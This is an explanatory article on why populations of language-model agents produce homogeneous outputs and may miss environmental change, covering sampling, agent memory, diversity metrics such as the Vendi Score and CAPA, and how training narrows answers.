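# Homogenisation and similarity bias in populations of language-model agents: why agents may fail to register change in their environment

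## What homogenisation, similarity bias and missed change mean

In research on AI agents, homogenisation means that the agents' outputs become more alike. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) running in a loop in which it receives observations, keeps some record of the past, and chooses actions or writes messages. Researchers and companies put many such agents together to write software, screen job applicants or simulate how people in a town behave. The agents in these groups often write nearly the same text as one another, and as they did a round earlier. They also sometimes carry on as before when their surroundings have changed. The sameness may explain the missed change, but this needs testing because either can occur without the other.

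An invented example helps to distinguish the three terms. Twenty agents run shops in a simulated town, where nearly all stock arrives by cart over one bridge. Every morning each agent posts a plan for the day. On day 10 the bridge closes, and a notice goes up in the square. On day 11 all twenty agents post almost the same plan as on day 9: wait for the delivery, restock the shelves, and offer a small discount after lunch.

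The baker's plan for day 11 matches the baker's plan for day 9, which is similarity across rounds, and it also matches the bookseller's plan, which is similarity across agents. No plan accounts for the bridge closure, so the agents have also failed to respond to an event, meaning a change in the environment that should alter what a competent agent does. If the bridge had stayed open, repeating the day 9 plan might have been sensible. An agent that rewrites its plan from scratch every morning but still waits for the cart shows hardly any similarity across rounds, yet it also misses the closure. Comparing day 11 with day 9 therefore cannot settle whether an agent responded. That requires comparing the agent's day 11 plan with the one it would have made that day had the bridge stayed open.

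### How an agent produces its output

Given some text, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, but suppose there are only three, and that after "Today I will" the model in each shop gives "restock" a probability of 0.80, "advertise" 0.15 and "close" 0.05. Two shops that draw independently will pick the same word about two times in three (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² ≈ 0.67), even though neither copies the other.

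Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "restock" rises from 0.80 to about 0.96, and the two shops agree 93% of the time. At 2, it drops to about 0.59, and they agree 44% of the time. At 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so copies with the same input give the same output, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. Another common setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps "restock" and "advertise", which together cover 0.95, and never draws "close".

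A higher temperature can make an agent's choices more varied without making them any more responsive to change. It makes "close" more likely on day 11, when closing might be a good idea, but it raises the probability by exactly as much on day 9.

Random sampling does not always add much variety either. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked each model each question twenty times in independent calls, with temperature and top-p at their default of 1, which is much the same as asking twenty copies that cannot talk to each other. The answers still varied less than people's did. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also found heavy repetition on open-ended requests at a temperature of 1.0. Since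 a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, the narrowness in such cases comes from the distribution itself.

The distribution changes from one day to the next because of the context, the text that the model receives when it produces its next output. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt and returns an answer without changing the model's parameters. Anything from an earlier call that should affect the next one has to go into the new prompt. A shop's plan for day 11 can therefore reflect the closure only if the context for that day contains something about it, such as the notice itself, a neighbour's message or the shop's own record that no cart came.

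The context has a maximum length, and in the standard design the amount of computation grows with the square of the context's length. The ordinary computer code wrapped around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, therefore has to select what goes in. It builds the prompt, processes the answer, carries out the action, collects the new observation and starts over.

In simulated towns, the harness usually includes a memory. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes the usual steps. The agent perceives only events within its local range. It stores them as short written entries, each with an importance score estimated by a language model. Before acting, the agent forms a query from its current situation, retrieves a few of the stored entries, reflects on them and plans for the near future.

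The design goes back to a town of 25 agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built on GPT-3.5. *LLMs Get a Life*, a plain-language account of that project, describes agents that store their observations, summarise them, and revise their plans as events unfold. Retrieval sometimes failed. *Generative Agents* (2023), the project's paper, reports that an agent named Tom retrieved only a fragment of what he had stored about a neighbour's Valentine's Day party, and answered that he was not sure there was one. The shop could miss the bridge closure in the same way if it stores the notice in memory on day 10 but does not retrieve it into context on day 11.

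### Why the agents are often one model

The twenty shops in the example probably run on a single model. When *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) appeared, the typical procedure was to use one base model and write each agent's identity in a prompt, and this practice has continued. In the experiments in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a team of code reviewers may have one agent each for security, correctness, readability and efficiency. Except in runs that deliberately mix models, the agents are all instances of the same model with different objectives and personas (descriptions of who the agent is supposed to be). Training a separate model for each role would cost far too much, whereas changing a prompt costs nothing. Even shops with different owners might use the same model or similar ones, since according to *Multi-Agent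 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a small number of similar models will probably power many of the world's agents if current trends continue.

So the baker differs from the bookseller by a few lines of text, and it matters how much those lines affect behaviour. The debate study's results are discouraging, though its models are now old. Its agents argued about American politics as Republicans or Democrats, and they tended to keep the base model's social biases even where these clashed with the identity in the prompt. When the researchers trained the base model further to shift its views, the agents' views shifted too, although their prompts had not changed. Giving agents different jobs therefore does not guarantee that they will make different plans. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes input heterogeneity, the variety of the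 personas that a researcher assigns, from output heterogeneity, the variety of what the agents then do.

### Alike or diverse, responsive or not

Agents may be similar to one another or different, and they may or may not respond to events. The town could have shown any of these four combinations on day 11.

| | The agents respond to the closure | The agents do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike** | All twenty order stock by boat, and the only boat is full by nine | All twenty wait for the cart |
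| **Diverse** | The baker orders by boat, the bookseller sells old stock, the grocer shuts for the day | The baker plans a new loaf, the bookseller a reading, the grocer a sale, and each counts on the cart |

All four can occur. *Align While Search* (2025) gives a clear example of agents that are alike and unresponsive. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to find an object in a household, with a new room layout and a new target in each run. It still kept to a small set of routes, and its ratio of distinct routes was 0.21, compared with 0.5 for the paper's proposed method. A different agent, trained on recorded searches, faced similar layouts with the objects in new places. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited the rooms in a sequence from its training. Each result comes from separate runs of one agent rather than from a population, but there is little difference between the two as long as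 copies exchange no messages.

This is also the combination an overseer is most likely to miss. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that failure looks just like agreement when every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence and none flags a problem.

Diverse agents can also miss a change. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), agents in the roles of different medical specialists discussed a case and shared a patient record. The roles produced different stances, with sceptical neurologists and more open rheumatologists, but an early note in the record continued to influence later reasoning even when newer evidence contradicted it. In the same simulations, beliefs shifted most reliably when a moderator or a prompt explicitly presented the contradiction to the agents. The range of specialists was the same in both situations, so role diversity does not explain the difference.

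In the remaining case, agents are alike and do respond to change. This case needs the least evidence because it follows from how sampling works. If the notice about the bridge enters twenty near-identical contexts and pushes the model's distribution strongly towards ordering by boat, nearly every shop orders by boat. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the shops all acting on them at once causes problems. Economists already worry about this happening when automated investors react to the same shock.

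### What the terms mean, and what they do not

"Similarity bias" has no settled meaning in this field. The sense that fits the town is an agent's tendency to produce output closer to its own earlier output, or to its peers' output, than the situation warrants. Nobody seems to have used the phrase that way in print before. The definition includes "than the situation warrants" because agents can be alike for a good reason, as when twenty of them all give the right answer to a sum.

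Similarity bias has an established meaning in the study of cultural evolution, where it concerns whom people choose to learn from. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* collects evidence that children prefer to learn from people who share their gender or accent. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* models the same preference mathematically. In the model, individuals live in niches that favour different behaviours. Each individual carries a visible tag, which learners can use to decide whom to copy. The bias can be useful because someone with the same tag may well face the same problems.

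Language-model agents show something close to this. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network populated only by AI agents, where agents tended to follow others whose posts resembled their own. Their posts were already similar when the link formed, so later mutual influence can't fully explain the resemblance. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) examines whether agents side with a peer of similar persona over one who has the facts right, and *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether a group boundary alone makes agents favour their own side. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told each model how similar its counterpart was. The effect on cooperation differed drastically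 between models, and a few cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed, not what it was.

Similarity bias concerns how agents treat others that resemble them. Homogenisation needs a separate name because the twenty shops could ignore one another completely and still post the same plan. The two may well reinforce each other, since an agent that follows similar agents will have more text like its own in its context.

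Homogeneity bias, a separate concept, is the tendency of models to portray some social groups as more uniform than others. In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the six, stories about Black people resembled one another more than stories about White people did, and in five of the six, stories about women resembled one another more than stories about men did. The bias is a difference between groups, so a model whose stories were equally repetitive for every group would not show it. Lee and Jeon also found that the model's uncertainty about the next token hardly differed between the groups, which in their view is why changing the temperature does not remove the bias.

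Even the more technical terms have different meanings in different papers. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) defines conformity as an agent's inclination to adopt its peer's previous answer when the two disagree, and obstinacy as its inclination to repeat its own. Ganesh and colleagues define conformity as a fall in the variance of the whole group's scores. If two agents swap answers, both have conformed in the first sense, but the group has not conformed in the second because the variance is unchanged. Ganesh and colleagues also use "inertia" to mean that the group's average score changes less and less from one round to the next. This can happen because the group has stopped taking in evidence or because it has settled on the right answer.

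Homogenisation has gone by several older names. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan described algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues described outcome homogenisation, where the same person gets the same result, such as a rejection, from one system after another. Jiang and colleagues introduced "artificial hivemind" to describe both one model repeating itself and different models converging on the same ideas. Ganesh and colleagues note that most of this earlier work treated models as isolated decision-makers that did not exchange messages.

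## How the similarity of agents is measured

A reader can see that the twenty shops' plans are alike, but comparing one town with another, or one week with the next, requires a numerical measure. Researchers usually use the same formulas to measure similarity across agents and across rounds. They have dozens to choose from, and one measure can rise while another falls on the same texts.

### Shared words and compression

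The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "Wait for the delivery, then restock the shelves" has eight words, seven of them different, so its ratio is 0.88. Twenty copies of that sentence joined into one text have 160 words but the same seven different ones, so the ratio drops to 0.04. The ratio also drops as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

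Word overlap compares two texts directly. A common version, Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words the texts share divided by the number of different words in both combined, usually leaving out common words like "the". Suppose the bookseller writes "Wait for the delivery, then restock the window". This plan and the baker's share "wait", "delivery" and "restock" out of five different words, which gives 0.6. If the grocer writes "Hold on until the cart arrives, then fill the racks", the overlap with the baker's plan is zero, although the two plans mean the same thing. BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, have the same weakness.

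Word counts can also miss a real difference. When Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) gave simulated social media users richer personas in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, the users' posts took more varied stances, but their lexical diversity hardly changed.

Normalised compression distance (NCD) uses a file compressor, which saves space by storing repeated material only once. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

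NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two of the baker's plans compress to 200 bytes each. If the joined text compresses to 210 bytes, the second plan added almost nothing, and the distance is 10/200 = 0.05. If it compresses to 390 bytes, the distance is 190/200 = 0.95. Averaging the distance over many pairs of one agent's texts shows whether the agent works from a template.

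Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, applied this to Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. The agents varied their wording but often said little about the posts they commented on. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% had an average distance of 0.8 or more between their own comments. However, 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under, and a language model acting as judge classed half of a sample of comments as spam or off-topic.

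The compression figure is doubtful. Shekkizhar and Earle chose not to use normalised compression distance (NCD) to match comments to posts because it is unreliable on short texts, where the compressor's fixed overhead dominates the result. The median comment was only 22 tokens long, so the same overhead could make an agent's comments look more different from one another than they are.

### Comparing meanings

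An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, treated as vectors. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), which each have length 5, this is 24/25 = 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. To measure similarity across a population, researchers usually average over all pairs of agents. A population of twenty agents has 190 pairs.

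This can catch the grocer's paraphrase, but the result is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They compared it with pairs of answers to different prompts, which typically score about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic, a language and a rough length. From the same models' answers, they selected pairs that answered one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. So two shops with different plans could score 0.7 merely because both were posting a plan for the day. Some convergence remains under this stricter comparison, since the original same-prompt pairs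 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

The score also depends on the embedding model. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built sets of Wikipedia sentences with controlled diversity, then tested whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. They varied the number of topics (variety), how evenly the sentences were spread over them (balance) and how far apart the topics were (disparity). The average pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one embedding model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third.

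Text length can also distort the comparison. On Moltbook, longer comments scored as more specific to their post on both word overlap and embeddings. The longer comments may have engaged more with the post, but a longer text also contains more that can match. If the shops' plans get shorter after the bridge closes, a change in their average similarity may be due to their length rather than the closure.

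### Counting distinct choices

When agents pick from a short list of options, their variety can be measured from the share p that chooses each option, without comparing texts. The effective number of choices is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over the options. If sixteen of the town's twenty shops wait for the cart, two order by boat and two close, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.64 and the effective number is e^0.64 ≈ 1.9, so the town is about as varied as one split evenly between two options.

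Whether an effective number of 1.9 is low depends on what people would do. The agents are too uniform if twenty human shopkeepers split eight, seven and five, which gives an effective number of 2.9, but too varied if nineteen of the twenty would wait. Patel and colleagues had such a comparison with people for their legal questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett that models' responses on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

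Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time written by language models compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and without a good human sample, they could not say whether the models' range of metaphors was unusually narrow. Such samples are getting harder to collect. They tried a small pilot with paid online workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

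The result can also depend on which answers are counted. Some of those 750 answers listed several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with these answers included and below 1.9 among answers that gave only one.

### The Vendi Score

Counting choices treats any two options as completely different, so "order by boat" and "order by ferry" count as two choices. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number to items that are partly alike. The user can supply any similarity function, such as the cosine similarity of embeddings or a rule for comparing actions, provided that every item has similarity 1 with itself and the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

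For n agents, put the similarities in an n by n table K, where row i and column j hold the similarity of agents i and j. Divide every entry by n. Then find the eigenvalues of K/n. An eigenvalue belongs to a set of weights on the agents that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The diagonal of K/n holds n entries of 1/n, so the eigenvalues add up to 1 and can stand in for the shares of the options:

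Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where λ runs over the eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing.

In a population of three agents, suppose A and B are identical and C is wholly different. The rows of K/3 are then (1/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1/3). Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, 1, 0) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), so one eigenvalue is 2/3. The weights (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) give the other two eigenvalues, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3 ≈ 0.64, and the score is its exponential, about 1.89. The score is below 2 because the two kinds of agent are not equally common.

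If every pair of the three agents has similarity 0.8, the weights (1, 1, 1) give (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.867. Weights with opposite signs for two agents, such as (1, −1, 0), give (1 − 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.067, and there are two linearly independent sets of this kind.

| Three agents | Eigenvalues of K/3 | Entropy | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wholly different | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 3 |
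| Two identical, one different | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Every pair at 0.8 | 0.867, 0.067, 0.067 | 0.49 | 1.62 |

The Vendi Score can distinguish between groups that have the same average similarity. Suppose four agents form two pairs, where the agents within each pair are identical and have nothing in common with the other pair. Two of the six comparisons score 1 and four score 0, so the average is 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for four agents who each have similarity 1/3 with all the others. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first group and about 3.5 for the second.

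Baseline similarity between answers also lowers this score. If different ideas in answer to one prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.7, twenty shops with twenty different ideas would score about 4.2. It would be a mistake to read that as only four distinct plans. To account for this, a researcher can rescale the similarities or also report the score for a reference group.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula into a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. The score of order 2, which is one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is 1.8 for the group with two identical agents. The score of infinite order depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is 1.5 for the same group.

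There is fairly good evidence that the Vendi Score tracks what people mean by diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals and asked five experts which of two sets was more diverse. The Vendi Score agreed with the experts in 87% of comparisons, and average pairwise distance agreed in 81%. In Su and colleagues' Wikipedia tests, the Vendi Score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order. Graph Entropy, a measure based on a network linking the texts, did best with 0.88, and Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance at all. However, each of their sets held 10,000 sentences, so their results may not apply to a group of twenty agents.

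Chen and colleagues also divided the Vendi Score by the number of agents in the group. This ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. They interpreted this as new agents increasingly overlapping with existing ones. But the score measured the variety of the finished proposals, one from each of 50 discussions per topic. The scored items can't have been the agents, because a Vendi Score can't exceed the number of items scored and the ratio for three agents was above 1. The score itself rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3, and the ratio fell because the score was divided by seven instead of three. The result shows that extra agents added little variety to the proposals, but not how many of the seven agents were redundant.

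### Same meaning, different form

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) compares 25 measures of similarity, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form. Meaning mattered most to the overall rating, but form contributed independently. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, and did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. Comparing the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. BLEU, which measures word overlap, also correlated more strongly with meaning, at 0.54. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85, the raters gave 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

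Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 responses per prompt from each of 18 models, on 279 open-ended prompts. For every measure they computed the average distance between responses from one model (D_intra), between responses from different models (D_inter), and between random responses to any prompts (D_random). They combined the three into

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

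N is 1 if responses from two models are no further apart than two responses from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within models, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, so N = 0.719/0.794 ≈ 0.91, the highest of all 25 measures. N was 0.34 for BLEU and only 0.10 for the stock phrases with which models end their answers. The models' responses were similar in meaning but differed in wording, and each model opened, closed and formatted its answers in its own way.

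The N of 0.91 should be interpreted with care because the random pairs answer different prompts, which makes D_random large and pushes N towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised a similar reference. In raw terms, responses from different models were still about 1.7 times as far apart as responses from the same model. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank measures and report the raw distances beside it.

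The study also compared fifteen of the models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance within models changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Embeddings alone would have suggested that the models were becoming more alike, because the embedding distance between them fell by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Model sizes varied across the years, and the study used small or lightweight models, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems. If it does hold, the agents in a town that runs on one model would become more alike with newer releases, because their similarity depends on the distance within that model.

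### Agreement on errors

Two good models will agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure, error consistency, which corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

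c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies. Two independent models with 90% accuracy match on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, then k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' replacement, CAPA, compares the answers themselves and the probabilities behind them. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The same calculation gave two shops a 67% chance of drawing the same word. CAPA then corrects for chance as before, but the expected agreement on wrong answers is calculated as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

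Suppose two models are certain of every answer, get the same half of a four-option test right, and always choose different wrong answers on the other half. Their error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.5 and the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 ≈ 0.33, so their CAPA score is 0.17/0.67 = 0.25.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, but pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time. On a second set, with more options, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Guessing is a lenient baseline, because some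 wrong options are more plausible than others and independent models would also tend to choose them, but this can't easily explain agreement as high as that pair's.

Two models' forecast errors can correlate strongly even if the models don't share a bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, defining the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. This doesn't establish a strong shared bias, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. If one forecaster answers 50% every time and another answers 40% every time, their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither forecast contains any information about the outcomes.

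All of these measures require a right answer. Most of the shops' daily plans don't have one, though waiting for the cart is clearly wrong after the bridge closes.

### Measuring behaviour

Twenty differently worded plans can lead to the same action, so the diversity of a population's behaviour has to be measured separately from the diversity of its wording. The Vendi Score can measure behavioural diversity if its similarity function compares actions. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to the skills of agents trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

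Robotics has measures designed to quantify how similar agents are. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) compare robots' policies, the rules that turn an observation into probabilities over actions. They give two robots the same observation and compute the Wasserstein distance between their action probabilities, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement. If one robot almost always drives at speed 1 and the other at speed 3, the distance is about 2. System Neural Diversity (SND) is this distance averaged over many observations from actual runs, then over all pairs of robots.

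Hierarchic social entropy, which Balch introduced in 2000, groups the robots instead. At a threshold l, robots whose behaviour differs by no more than l fall into one cluster, and E(l) is the Shannon entropy of the cluster sizes. The measure adds up E(l) over all thresholds:

HSE = ∫ E(l) dl, from 0 to ∞.

Suppose robots A and B differ by 1, and C differs from both by 4. Below a threshold of 1, there are three clusters, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Between 1 and 4, there are two clusters, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Above 4, there is one cluster, with zero entropy. Multiplying each entropy by the width of its threshold range and adding the results gives 1 × 1.58 + 3 × 0.92 ≈ 4.3. SND for the same robots is the average of the pairwise differences, (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.

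HSE and SND diverge when a population contains copies. Suppose a population has two robots whose behaviour differs by 1, and it is then expanded to ten of each. HSE stays at 1 because the robots still split evenly into two clusters. SND falls from 1 to 0.53 because nearly half of the pairs now consist of identical robots. SND is therefore suited to measuring how redundant a population is, and HSE to measuring how many kinds of behaviour it contains and how far apart they are.

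SND ties behaviour to particular agents, so it can miss diversity when agents trade roles. If the baker and the bookseller swap jobs at noon, a comparison of the two over the whole day may find no difference, because each has done both jobs. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policies are uniform by SND although the policies in use are diverse throughout. The paper's alternative, Neural Manifold Diversity, averages the same distances over the behaviours in use, regardless of which agents carry them out.

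The idea behind these measures applies to language-model agents, but the formulas apply only partly. SND's exact formula assumes that each action is a number, such as a speed, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. A language model produces text, and no exact formula gives the distance between two models' distributions over all possible plans. SND also requires all agents to have the same possible observations and actions, whereas each shop's context contains that shop's own memories.

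In a workable version, every shop receives the same notice and chooses a response from a fixed menu, over many trials. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two shops' choice frequencies, then replaces the Wasserstein distance. If the baker waits in 80% of trials and orders by boat in 20%, and the bookseller waits in 60% and orders by boat in 40%, the distance is 0.2. McKee and colleagues measured diversity this way in 2022 for trained agents with discrete actions. If the shops have a memory, the harness must also discard the answers after the test, or the agents will remember it.

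## Similarity that comes from training

Two shops that have never exchanged a message can still post the same plan, even if their models come from different companies, because the models have learned from much of the same text and then gone through similar further training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of instructions with good answers. In preference training, people (or models standing in for them) judge which answers are better, and the developer adjusts the model towards those. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

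Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes the answers alike. The stage matters because biased preference data needs a different fix from a habit the model picked up in pretraining.

### How alike independent answers are

In the largest measurement, Jiang and colleagues filtered real requests to a chatbot down to about 26,000 that have no single right answer, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times in independent calls. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

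Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of the same phone case shared whole phrases. Two versions of the Qwen model gave the same motto, word for word.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because even different ideas score about 0.7 when they answer the same prompt. For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be one if every model kept entirely to its own kind of answer, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. An average of eight suggests that the models overlap but remain partly distinct.

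The finding that individual models repeat themselves has held up better. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 mostly newer models on twelve metaphor topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They disputed the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The remaining answers contained many rare ideas. This matters for the remedy because a prompt can only bring out alternatives the model can produce.

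### Learning from the same text

Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes of the similarity, but did not test them. Patel and colleagues list similar possible causes. Many developers draw on the same web archives, such as Common Crawl, and nearly all use the same basic architecture and the same next-token objective.

Overlapping data can give separate models similar probabilities without making either model's output less varied. Pretraining penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the token that came next. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that shopkeepers' plans in the training text open with restocking 40% of the time, a discount 30%, advertising 20% and tidying 10%. If two companies train models on this text, both models will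 learn roughly those probabilities. Their agents will then choose the same opening about 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), as often as two copies of one model would.

Training text may be a poor sample of what people do or think, because some people write far more than others and some opinions spread more easily. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) call this the biased sample hypothesis in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. If shopkeepers seldom write about blocked roads, all the models may underrate the chance of a blocked road.

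### How a taste for the familiar narrows the answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the later narrowing to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer a conventional joke to an unusual one that is just as good, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to tell the conventional joke.

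The argument in *Verbalized Sampling* starts by splitting the reward that answer y to prompt x receives into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's true usefulness, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, used as a measure of its familiarity. The weight α is how much raters favour familiar text, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

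Preference training looks for a new distribution π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. In the usual formulation it maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The familiarity part of the reward contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. This leaves

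π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The second factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so only the power γ matters when comparing them. If raters favour familiar text at all, α is positive and γ is above one.

In the shop example, suppose the four openings are equally useful and α is twice β, so γ is 3. The cubes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1. Dividing each cube by 0.1 gives the new probabilities: 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. Two agents now choose the same opening about 49% of the time, up from 30%, although restocking is no more useful than before.

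Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third. When the model chooses a single token, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo this. In longer text, raising the temperature works poorly because it acts on each token separately and makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

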